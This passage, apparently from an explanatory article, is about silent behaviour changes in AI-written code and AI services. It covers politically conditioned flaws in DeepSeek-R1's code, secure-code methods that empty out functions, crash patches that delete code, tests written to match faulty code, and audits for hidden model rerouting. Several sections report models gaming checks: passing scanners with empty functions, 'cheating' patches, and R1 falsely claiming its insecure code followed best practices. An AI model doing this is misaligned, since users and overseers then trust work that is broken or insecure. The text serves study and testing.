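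Users can't tell from a particular answer that a better one would have been possible. But a customer who has read the announcement expects code at the level of Opus 5.5 in those areas and receives it, so the limit is more like a product's stated capacity than a silent change. The limit also can't explain the Keeper case if Mark is right that the company was using Opus 5.5.

A less deliberate example may come from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, examines code the model writes. The researchers ran the full model themselves, which ruled out any filters that DeepSeek puts around its own service. They gave it programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as a location or a group's name.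 Some concerned subjects the Chinese government considers politically sensitive, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the programs had severe security vulnerabilities, compared with 19% without such details. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 43% (27.2 ÷ 19 − 1).

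One of the study's examples was a request for code to process PayPal payment notifications for a financial institution in Tibet. R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, where anyone who can read the code can steal them, and the result wasn't valid PHP. R1 nevertheless described its code as following PayPal's best practices.

The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in about 45% of cases. Sometimes it made a detailed plan in its reasoning, including how to write the code, and then gave a one-line refusal. Since no outside filter was running, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusal came from the model's weights and called it an "intrinsic kill switch".

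CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the researchers suggested that training R1 to comply had taught it to associate certain names with something bad. That association might then have affected unrelated work. Similarly, in research on emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in many other situations. The cause could also be R1's training data. If the code it contained in connection with Tibet was of lower quality, R1 might imitate that quality even without political training.

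The increase from 19% to 27.2% may not be due to Tibet alone, because the second prompt also mentions an industrial control system. The Washington Post had reported earlier CrowdStrike results that September, in which requests for industrial control software produced flawed code 22.8% of the time even without a sensitive customer. If the two experiments are comparable, Tibet accounts for only about 4.4 of the 8.2 percentage points. The largest effect in the earlier results came from naming the Islamic State as the customer, which raised the figure to 42.1%. The Islamic State is a sensitive subject outside China too, so an explanation based only on Chinese political rules is incomplete.

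It also matters how many details the researchers tried before reporting the most striking one. Suppose, for illustration, that they tried 100 details, that none had any effect, and that each produced 250 programs. With a true rate of 19%, the standard error of each result is

√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The highest of 100 such results would typically be about 2.5 standard errors above the average, or roughly 25%, so 27.2% is only slightly higher than expected. CrowdStrike also found that politically sensitive details, as a group, tended to have larger effects. This is stronger evidence because chance would not favour those details over others. The weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same control system in Tibet and, say, Norway.

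Even if the whole 8.2-point increase is real, about 190 of every 272 vulnerable programs written for the Tibetan system would have been vulnerable anyway. A customer in Lhasa who found a vulnerability in R1's code and blamed the mention of Tibet would therefore have about a 30% chance (82 ÷ 272) of being right, and nothing in the code would show whether they were.

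## Security fixes and defensive code that break what the program was for

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote insecure code even when the prompt mentioned nothing sensitive. Other models write insecure code too, and researchers have developed many methods for making it safer. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort these methods by when they act. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey. This one also includes new experiments.)

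Developers can fine-tune a model for security, often on pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs. They can also add security advice or examples of safe code to the prompt. As the model generates code one token (a word or part of one) at a time, constrained generation rules out or discourages tokens that would lead to a known danger. In automatic repair, a tool checks the finished draft and the model revises it, often until the tool finds nothing wrong.

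That tool is often a vulnerability scanner, which analyses code without running it and looks for dangerous patterns. Suppose a hospital wants a function that lists the files in a ward's folder:

```python
def list_files(folder):
    return subprocess.getoutput("ls -1 " + folder)
```

The function sends its text to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. If someone enters `ward7; rm -r records` as the folder, the shell lists the files for ward 7 and then deletes the records. This attack is called command injection. A good repair would keep the folder's name separate from the command. But this version satisfies the scanner too:

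```python
def list_files(folder):
    return ""
```

All four methods can produce secure code that no longer does its job. A model told to avoid shell commands may leave out the step that needed one, and a constraint that forbids the shell call may have the same effect. Training that rewards code only for having no vulnerabilities also rewards code that does nothing. A repair loop that stops when the scanner finds no problem will stop at an empty function.

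### Scoring security and function together

Patir and colleagues used two benchmarks that run each program through functional tests and also attack it. CWEval has 119 short programming tasks in five languages, and BaxBench has 392 tasks that each call for a web application. Suppose a model writes one program for each of N tasks, c of the programs work, and s of them both work and resist the attacks. Then:

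- share that work = c/N
- share that work and are secure (the joint score) = s/N
- share of working programs that are secure = s/c

An empty function adds nothing to the joint score. The last measure, s/c, is easier to misread because it excludes every program that a security method broke.

These are the CWEval results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, an OpenAI coding model, as counts out of 119:

| Method | Work | Work and are secure | Secure share of working programs |
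|---|---|---|---|
| No security help | 101 | 72 | 71.3% |
| Security reminder in the prompt | 98 | 86 | 87.8% |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 71 | 68 | 95.8% |
| Codex agent, with files and a shell | 115 | 109 | 94.8% |

Self-criticism has the best figure in the last column, yet it produced four fewer usable programs than no help. Patir and colleagues conclude that such interventions can over-steer, meaning the model makes a plausible security improvement but loses behaviour the task required. In one task, where the program had to run `ls -1`, the open model Qwen2.5 replaced the command with a library function for reading folders, which blocked command injection but failed the functional test. In another, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini changed the encryption method from AES-CBC to AES-GCM. Many security engineers would prefer GCM, but the benchmark decrypted the result with CBC, so it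 couldn't read the output.

Security and function can also improve together. The Codex agent raised the joint score from 60.5% to 91.6% on CWEval, and from 34.2% to 41.8% on BaxBench. Patir and colleagues attribute this to better software construction, since the agent uses the same model and so has no extra security knowledge. With the simple reminder, 20 CWEval tasks went from failing the security test to passing it, and 6 went from passing to failing.

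More specific advice did worse on the joint score. When prompts named the security principles relevant to each task, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 percentage points, but fewer programs worked, so the joint score fell by 1.1 points. A fine-tuning method called SafeCoder raised Qwen2.5's joint score on BaxBench from 3.8% to 8.4% but lowered it by about a point on CWEval. Each model wrote only one program per task, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

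### Secure programs that do nothing

Researchers used to measure security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, so a method could score well on both even if its secure programs didn't work. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-evaluated four methods by measuring security and functionality on the same tasks. SafeCoder and SVEN use fine-tuning, CodeGuard+ combines constrained generation with security hints in the prompt, and PromSec repeatedly scans and repairs the code.

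One task was to write a function that creates files containing random numbers. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a working version that built a folder path from unchecked input, which could let an attacker reach other folders. With CodeGuard+ switched on, the model wrote only the import lines and the function's opening line, and this output passed all the security checks.

The methods also damaged code that needed no repair. Without a security method, the models wrote working, secure programs for some of the BigCodeBench tasks. For an average of 42% of those tasks, the same model with a security method wrote a program that didn't work.

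Dai and colleagues also inspected 183 cases in which DeepSeek-Coder had gone from a working but insecure program to a secure but broken one. In 143 of them (78%), the model had left out the risky code. The same was true in 58 of 63 cases (92%) with PromSec.

Even a joint score depends on the scanner. CodeQL rated about 99% of the programs in one set secure, while Bandit rated 75% secure and Bearer 65%. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, CodeQL found only 2 of 21 real vulnerabilities. The language model Llama 3.3 found all 21, but it also flagged every harmless program.

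Most of the models in this study were small and are now old, and stronger models may lose less. PromSec cut GPT-3.5's joint score on BigCodeBench from 32.2% to 24.5%, but it cut GPT-4o's only from 37.7% to 35.6%.

Changing the training reward can prevent the crudest deletions. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, point out that empty code would always count as safe. Their system, SecCoderX, gives a program 2 points if a trained detector finds no vulnerability in it, and adds a score for structural similarity to the original model's answer. For length, it adds 1 point if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than that answer, and subtracts 2 points if it is less than half as long.

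If the system simply adds these scores, and similarity runs from 0 to 1, an empty function gets about 0, an unchanged vulnerable program gets 2, and a safe program with light edits gets nearly 4. SecCoderX raised a combined measure of security and function by about 10% over the original models, while earlier methods often lowered it by 14% to 54%.

Length is still a crude test. The condition that skipped "overdose" records added one line to the two-line dose function, an increase of exactly 50%, so the change would get the full point for length.

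### Patches that stop a crash

Some vulnerabilities cause obvious failures, such as crashes. Fuzzing tools look for crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs, and a model can then try to write a patch.

Meta (2025) introduced AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for such patches, with the example of a C function that copies its input into a space for eight characters. Longer inputs overrun the space. One repair copies only the first seven characters and uses the last place to mark the end. Here it is with a patient's ID as the input:

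```c
char id[8];
strncpy(id, input, 7);
id[7] = '\0';
```

The program no longer crashes, but `WARD7-0412` and `WARD7-0388` both become `WARD7-0`, so the program may treat two patients as one. Meta also mentions checking the length first, which would let the program reject a long ID with an error.

Meta tested several models on 113 of the simpler bugs. For about 60% of the bugs, the models produced a patch that compiled and stopped the crash. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its behaviour with that of the developers' fixed version. Only 5% to 11% of the bugs had a patch that also passed these checks. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

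Security experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the extra fuzzing, and accepted only five. The automatic comparison accepted all five, so it was not too strict, but it also wrongly passed seven others. Some of the bad patches altered or removed code to avoid the crash without fixing its cause, which Meta called "cheating". This happened more often when Meta asked a model to try again in the same conversation.

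Newer agents do much better, but they still stop more crashes than they fix correctly. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 213 tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks and met a stricter standard in 59.2%. That standard required the patch to stop related crashes, pass the project's tests and give the same output as a correct repair on harmless inputs. The averages for all 11 agents were 83.1% and 45.3%.

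An agent called Buttercup fixed a crash in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Other patches rejected valid inputs along with the dangerous ones. If Shen and colleagues had not compared outputs, they would have counted an average of 8.1 percentage points more tasks as solved.

They had deliberately chosen bugs whose causes lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so agents may do better on ordinary bugs. Models have also improved since. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a November leaderboard for finding and patching security bugs, the top model scored 80.36% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.31%. However, these scores don't show how many patches preserved the program's other behaviour.

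1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers harder and more recent flaws. The company analysed 6,080 patches that ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six vulnerabilities. Of these, 26.0% were clean fixes. Another 20.1% removed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. So about 44% of the patches that removed the vulnerability without adding another changed unrelated behaviour.

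1Password deliberately put wrong information in some of its prompts. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with accurate guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance. Critics told the company that its constraints, such as cost limits, may have held the agents back. All six flaws needed changes in several places, so the percentages don't apply to simple bugs.

### Patches that leave the vulnerability in place

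A patch can change too little as well as too much. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) defines both errors with sets of inputs. Let I_bug contain the inputs that the original program handles wrongly, I_correct those it handles properly, and I_patch those for which the patch changes the behaviour. An ideal patch corrects everything in I_bug and touches nothing else. The two errors are:

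- Incomplete: I_patch ⊂ I_bug, so some bad inputs still cause the old behaviour.
- Overreaching: I_patch ∩ I_bug ≠ ∅ and I_patch ∩ I_correct ≠ ∅, so the patch affects some or all of the bad inputs but also breaks some good ones.

Patches that pass a benchmark's checks are often incomplete or break existing behaviour. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a repair system that produced 77 patches that passed such checks but were wrong on manual inspection. Of these, 44 were incomplete or too specific, and 33 broke existing behaviour. The system in *P2Patch* (2026) attacks its own patches after they have blocked the original exploit. In 41 of 99 runs, it found another way to reach the same vulnerability.

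A command-injection example from Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, shows how this can happen. An agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It renamed some variables, added a check on the input's length, and kept the shell call. Applied to the hospital's function, the patch might look like this:

```python
def list_files(folder_name):
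    if len(folder_name) > 100:
        raise ValueError("Folder name too long")
    return subprocess.getoutput("ls -1 " + folder_name)
```

The input `ward7; rm -r records` is only 20 characters long, so it passes the 100-character limit and still deletes the records. The available tests in Bai's example used only harmless inputs, and the patch passed them all. The hospital's version is overreaching by the definitions above, because it rejects legitimate folder names longer than 100 characters along with any attack of that length.

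Bai and colleagues ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks and confirmed 170 "silent failures" in 1,030 valid runs. In each, the code passed the available functional checks but was insecure. The agent had left out a necessary defence in 82 cases, written an inadequate one in 36, and introduced a new vulnerability in 52. In systems with a separate reviewer agent, the reviewer rarely flagged the flaw, possibly because it checked whether the task was finished and didn't reconsider the code's security.

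All seven systems used the same older model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers chose some tasks to fill gaps in their categories. The 170 cases therefore show how such failures arise, but not how often current agents produce them. An incomplete patch also isn't necessarily a silent change in the sense used here, since the program may behave exactly as it did before, but it is dangerous because people believe the program is fixed.

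An incomplete patch can replace a crash with a silent error. Shen and colleagues describe a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a function call had 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler was supposed to pack them into a list, but in one situation it didn't. When the code ran, mruby treated the first argument as the list, read the wrong memory and crashed. An agent's patch checked whether the first argument was a list, which stopped the reported crash. But if the first argument is itself a list, it passes the check, and mruby uses its contents as if they were all the arguments. The program then keeps running and computes an answer from the wrong data.

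Passing tests is also weak evidence that an ordinary bug fix is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews a study of 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. In differential tests, which compare two versions on the same inputs, 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide on the other 51. The developers' fix may include incidental changes, so a difference from it isn't always a mistake.

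### Errors that become ordinary numbers

The mruby patch hid an error by accident, whereas some defensive code is written to do so. Here is a function that adds up a patient's doses for the day from a database:

```python
def total_today(db, patient):
    rows = db.doses_today(patient)
    return sum(row["mg"] for row in rows)
```

A coding model might "harden" it like this:

```python
def total_today(db, patient):
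    try:
        rows = db.doses_today(patient)
        return sum(row["mg"] for row in rows)
    except Exception:
        logging.warning("Could not read doses, returning 0")
        return 0
```

If the database connection drops briefly, the first version stops with an error. The second version returns 0, which is also the correct total for a patient who has had none of the drug. If the patient has already had 750 mg, the program that checks the daily limit can approve another dose, as it did when the filter dropped a record, and the only warning is in a log.

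The second version also hides programming mistakes. If the developer misspells the column name "mg", the first version fails as soon as it runs on a real dose record, while the second reports 0 for every patient. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) has a smaller example of the same problem. If a program crashes because it divides by zero, replacing the zero with any other number stops the crash but probably gives a wrong result.

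Models may learn this habit from training that penalises crashes and failed tests, because code that hides errors is less likely to crash or fail a test. In that case, the extra lines are there to pass tests and aren't a safeguard. The same lines would be a safeguard if the model added them to keep a hospital system running, and the false 0 would then be a silent change.

There are good reasons to tolerate errors in production, where people depend on the program. A screen that lists thirty patients shouldn't go blank because the program can't read one patient's records. The experiments by Rinard and colleagues showed that servers could keep working after errors that would otherwise have stopped them. *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016) describes a system that generates patches from failures in production. It found at least one patch for each of 34 failures. For one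 bug, only 5 of the 13 patches it generated were valid, so finding a way to keep the program running was easier than finding a correct one.

The hospital can keep the screen running without inventing a total. This code uses the first version of `total_today` and handles database errors for each patient separately:

```python
def ward_totals(db, patients):
    totals = {}
    for patient in patients:
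        try:
            totals[patient] = total_today(db, patient)
        except DatabaseError:
            totals[patient] = None
            alert_staff(patient)
    return totals
```

The screen can show "unavailable" for one patient and correct totals for the others. A misspelled column name still stops the program, because the code catches only database errors. If the program that approves doses tries to add the next dose to the missing total, Python raises an error because `None` isn't a number. But a developer annoyed by that error can remove it by writing `totals[patient] or 0`, and the program will again treat the patient who has had 750 mg as having had none.

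## Tests that reveal changed behaviour

A careful reader of the ward screen's code could spot `totals[patient] or 0`. Most changed programs are much longer, and few people read them line by line. It would help to have a tool that takes the old program and the new one and reports whether they ever behave differently. No tool can do this for every pair of programs, and a short function shows why:

```python
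def total_dose_2(records):
    mystery()
    return sum(record["mg"] for record in records)
```

Suppose `mystery` does some calculation and throws away the result. If it finishes, `total_dose_2` returns the same totals as the original dose function. If it runs forever, `total_dose_2` never returns. A tool that could always determine whether the two functions behave alike could also determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in every case. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, generalises this result. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

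The theorem doesn't rule out tools that sometimes return "unknown" or tools that handle only restricted kinds of program. It doesn't rule out testing either. A test can prove that two programs differ by finding one input on which they do, but even a million inputs on which they agree don't prove that they will agree on the next one.

### Comparing two versions

In a differential test of the dose function, the hospital could replay past days' records through the version from before an edit and the current one, and compare the totals:

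```python
for records in saved_days:
    old = total_dose_old(records)
    new = total_dose_new(records)
    if old != new:
        print(records, old, new)
```

If the edit added the condition that skips "overdose" records, the loop prints 750 and 350 for the patient with three records. This reveals the change without anyone having to work out the right total in advance, but someone still has to decide which of the two is right.

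The test cannot detect a fault that both versions share. If a filter sits between the database and the function, both versions receive two records and return 350, so the comparison has to cover the whole path from the database, once with the filter and once without. The test also misses the fault if no label on the saved days contained "overdose". If a model put the condition in its first draft, there is no older version to compare.

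One substitute is to have several models write the function separately and compare the results. That works only if they don't all make the same mistake. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security company asked three leading models of the time to translate a C function that adds 1 to a number. All three produced the same Python, and none pointed out that the languages treat large numbers differently. In C, adding 1 to the largest number the type can hold has no defined result, so the program might wrap around to another number or crash, whereas Python returns a bigger number. Comparing the three translations with each other would have shown no difference, and comparing one of them with the C original could show a difference only at that largest number.

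### Changing the input in a known way

A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. It needs neither an old version of the program nor a known right answer. For example, if a program totals the amounts in a patient's records, reordering the records or changing their labels shouldn't change the total, and doubling every amount should double it. If the list is split in two, the totals of the two parts should add up to the total for the whole list.

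Here is how those checks do against four faulty versions of the dose function:

| Faulty version | Reorder | Split | Relabel | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips "overdose" records | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Leaves out the last record | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Lowers any amount above 300 mg to 300 mg | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Always returns 0 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

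The version that skips records passes three of the checks because it treats every record separately and consistently. Relabelling catches it only if the old or new labels include the word "overdose", so swapping "morning" for "evening" would miss it. The version that always returns 0 passes every check, since twice 0 is 0, so it's worth including at least one case with a known answer.

### Stating a rule and generating the inputs

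In a property-based test, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates inputs that might break it. This test uses Hypothesis, a library for Python:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

record = st.fixed_dictionaries({
    "mg": st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=1000),
    "label": st.text(),
})

@given(st.lists(record), record)
def test_adding_a_record(records, extra):
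    before = total_dose(records)
    assert total_dose(records + [extra]) == before + extra["mg"]
```

Adding a record should raise the total by exactly that record's amount. All four faulty versions break this rule for some input, including the one that always returns 0. Together with a check that an empty list gives 0, the rule fully determines the function, because adding records one at a time to an empty list can produce any list.

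But the version that skips "overdose" records would almost certainly pass this test, because Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, with labels of more or less random characters. Even if it used only lowercase letters, eight random letters would spell "overdose" about once in 209 billion attempts (26⁸). The tester can fix this by drawing the labels from the hospital's own database. After finding a failure, Hypothesis also searches for a simpler input that still fails. Here that might be a single 1 mg record labelled "evening, overdose watch", which points fairly directly to the label.

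### Proofs for restricted programs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. If a program handles a fixed amount of data and has no open-ended loops, software called a solver can often find the proof automatically.

Take lists of exactly three records. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the amounts, and let w₁ be 1 if the first label contains "overdose" and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for w₂ and w₃. Then:

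- original total = a₁ + a₂ + a₃
- edited total = (1 − w₁)a₁ + (1 − w₂)a₂ + (1 − w₃)a₃
- difference = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

The solver searches for values that make the difference nonzero. It soon finds w₁ = 1 and a₁ = 1 with the rest at 0, which describes a list on which the two versions disagree. If the edit had only added the amounts in reverse order, the solver would report that no such values exist, which would prove that the versions agree on every list of three records. Proving this for lists of any length requires induction, which involves showing that the versions agree on the empty list, and that if they agree on some list, they still agree after one more record is added.

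A proof of equivalence holds only under its assumptions. If someone restricts the solver to the labels "morning", "noon" and "evening", every w is 0, and the solver correctly proves that the edited version is equivalent to the original. But that proof doesn't cover the patient on overdose watch. A proof about the function also doesn't cover a filter that removes records before they reach it.

Programmers already rely on compilers to rewrite whole programs without changing what they do, and treat any change in behaviour as a bug in the compiler. Trail of Bits wants tools that could prove that a language model's edits also preserve behaviour, but concedes that such tools will be hard to build.

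### Tests by the model that wrote the code

All of these methods depend on somebody's idea of what the function should do. If the model that added the "overdose" condition also writes the tests, it may produce this one:

```python
def test_overdose_records_are_excluded():
    assert total_dose(three_records) == 350
```

The test passes, but a later repair would make it fail. Keeper's unit test may have had the same problem.

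The expected result in a test is called its oracle. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) examined oracles for code from 24 Java projects and found that those generated by language models mainly captured what the code did, whether or not the developers intended it. They still had more potential to find faults than oracles from EvoSuite, an older test generator. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports a follow-up study in which a model generated tests from faulty code. The faults carried over into the tests, and the detection rate fell from 25% to about 14%. Both studies worked mostly with small pieces of code, and current models may do better.

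The 2026 paper also points out a problem with how people usually evaluate test generators. They check whether the tests pass and whether they run the changed lines, and the test that expects 350 does both.

Tests written before a change are safer to rely on than tests rewritten to match it. A user asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a Trail of Bits engineer's tool for finding copied code. Claude blamed a function that called itself repeatedly and rewrote it as a loop, but the real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac treats as the same name by default. The crash stopped, but Vendetect's output was now empty, and the existing unit tests failed. If Claude had also rewritten the tests to match the new function, they might have passed despite the empty output.

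A model can still write useful tests if it works only from the request, before any code exists. Using a different model may help too, but the three identical translations from C show that different models can overlook the same thing.

### How many cases to try

Suppose a fault affects a share p of cases and a tester picks n cases independently at random. The chance that all n miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of hitting it once, the tester needs

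n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about 3 ÷ p.

| Share of cases affected | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 6.5%, Keeper's figure for members whose preferences the system dropped | 45 |
| 0.03%, Anthropic's estimate for its hidden limits on Fable 5 | 9,985 |

A tester may run an affected case without noticing the change. If the tester recognises only half of the affected cases, p is effectively 3.25% in the Keeper example, and the number of tests needed rises from 45 to 91. A weakened answer may be much harder to recognise than a missing preference.

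The formula also assumes that every case has the same chance of being affected, independently of the others. That assumption failed badly for an ordinary bug at Anthropic in August and September 2025, which sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, where they got worse answers. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, 2025). At that rate, 18 independent requests would have had a 95% chance of including a misrouted one. But Anthropic explained that the routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it would probably handle the follow-ups too. Eighteen messages in one conversation were therefore closer to a single independent request, with an 84% chance of missing the bug. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, so the other 70% would not have found the bug even by examining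 all their own traffic.

Anthropic also had trouble finding the problem. In a passage Willison quotes, the company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Safeguards respond to content, so their effects are concentrated among certain users. The hidden limits on Fable 5 would not have affected a hospital that never asked about training language models, and even a million of its requests would not have revealed them. At a laboratory that asked about little else, the limits might have affected 30% of requests, and a test of nine would probably have included an affected one.

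Tests are therefore more useful when they target likely triggers. The hospital can list the alarming words its software has to handle and write a pair of tests for each, identical except that one uses a neutral word instead. For example, two lists of records could have the same amounts, with one labelled "evening, overdose watch" and the other "evening, routine watch". If the totals differ, the label is the cause. Three or four such pairs could find what thousands of random lists would miss. But targeted tests find only the triggers that somebody thinks of, and few testers would have listed wildlife crime, so some random cases from real use are still worth running.

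### What a model service reports about itself

When the hospital uses a hosted model, the part that changes is on the provider's computers. The easiest way to check for changes is to save the information that comes with every reply.

For Claude, Anthropic provides a list called `usage.iterations`, with an entry for each model that attempted the request. An entry of type `fallback_message` means that a fallback model ran, and it appears even in later replies that carry no marker. When a streamed answer switches models partway, the opening event names the requested model, so a program that logs the name from that event will wrongly record Fable 5 for an answer that Opus 4.8 finished. If the answer isn't streamed, Anthropic discards the first model's partial output and the fallback model starts over, so a single model writes the whole function.

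Evaluation software can keep these records automatically. Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model gave each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Its fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores the option and shows a warning. The same tests might therefore get fallback answers on Anthropic's API and refusals on those clouds.

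OpenAI has offered a field called `system_fingerprint`, which it describes as an identifier for the combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings behind an answer. Microsoft recommends using the field to monitor changes to the systems behind its own service. The fingerprint is an unreliable sign of such changes, because it also changes when users alter their own request settings. In the OpenAI forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported getting two different fingerprints in four calls to the same model.

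None of these fields helps with a safeguard that the provider has decided not to report.

### Repeating the same tasks

The hospital can also keep a fixed set of coding tasks, run them every day, and watch the success rate. Small sets are too noisy for this. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the standard error of one day's result can be as large as

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

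and for the difference between two days it can reach 8 points. A fall from 80% to 70% could easily be chance. Running 300 tasks five times each brings the error for one day down to about 1 point, but at thirty times the cost. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention a project called DailyBench that monitored five services with benchmarks and gave up after 40 days because of the expense.

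A model can also change with little effect on its benchmark score. Providers often quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and quantized versions of Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The ordinary version scored 78.17% and the quantized version 77.84%. A provider could also recognise the questions in a public benchmark and send only those to the full model.

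The hospital's own tasks are harder to recognise as tests, and the hospital can make them more sensitive. If it asks for the dose function every day and runs the property-based test on each version with real labels, it will notice when the function starts skipping "overdose" records, even if the model's general success rate hasn't changed.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A more direct approach is to compare the text itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two piles of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the API. Their measure of similarity, k, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the piles, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

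MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, and E means the average over many pairs. Suppose that two answers from the same pile match at 9 positions on average, and two from different piles match at 6. The distance is 9 + 9 − 2 × 6 = 6. If the API served the same model, answers would match about as often across piles as within them, and the distance would be close to 0. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester combines the piles, splits the answers at random into two new ones, and repeats this many times to see how often the random piles are that far apart.

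In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differed from the real model more than a completely different model would have. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, using only prompts that asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. This suggests the test could also detect extra safety training, since training for one purpose tends to change a model's behaviour on other tasks.

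The method works poorly when the API changes only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed a quantized Llama model with the original so that the quantized version supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag an honest service. Simpler methods did worse. Text classifiers, which sort answers by style, were right about half the time at telling a quantized model from the original. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family and maker, and an instruction hidden from the user could change that answer.

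Chauvin and colleagues made detection much cheaper by looking for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but at a tie the model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. Three identical answers to one such prompt aren't enough to show a change, because an unchanged model would produce them with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼. The method therefore combines results from five prompts, which reduces that probability to (¼)⁵, about one in a thousand.

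To detect partial rerouting, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the API for random numbers. Each language model's answers deviate from true randomness in a distinctive way, which a classifier can learn to recognise. In tests with pairs of clearly different models, it took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to detect that 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of requests, respectively, had gone to the wrong model. These numbers are close to the 3 ÷ p rule, which gives 60, 30, 15 and 7.5.

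| Test | Requests to the API per check | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15, each for one token | A changed model scores higher than an unchanged one in about 90% of random pairings |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80 | Average detection rate of 85% when 30% of requests go to another model, with 1.7% false alarms |

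Checking one endpoint every hour by Chauvin's method would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against $67 for the version of Gao's test that came closest in accuracy. Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a model twice the size. The method detects any change, whatever its cause. It doesn't work where the service hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too.

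Zhang and colleagues excluded 54 of their 272 model pairs from the 85% figure because the models were too similar, many of them from the same family. This is a serious gap for testing safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reroute flagged requests to another of their own models.

Another method, *KBF* (2026), tests a model by requesting figures at the edge of its knowledge. It is meant to catch resellers who pass off cheap models as expensive ones. In its evaluation, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 honest services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers and found evidence of false claims about which model some of their endpoints served.

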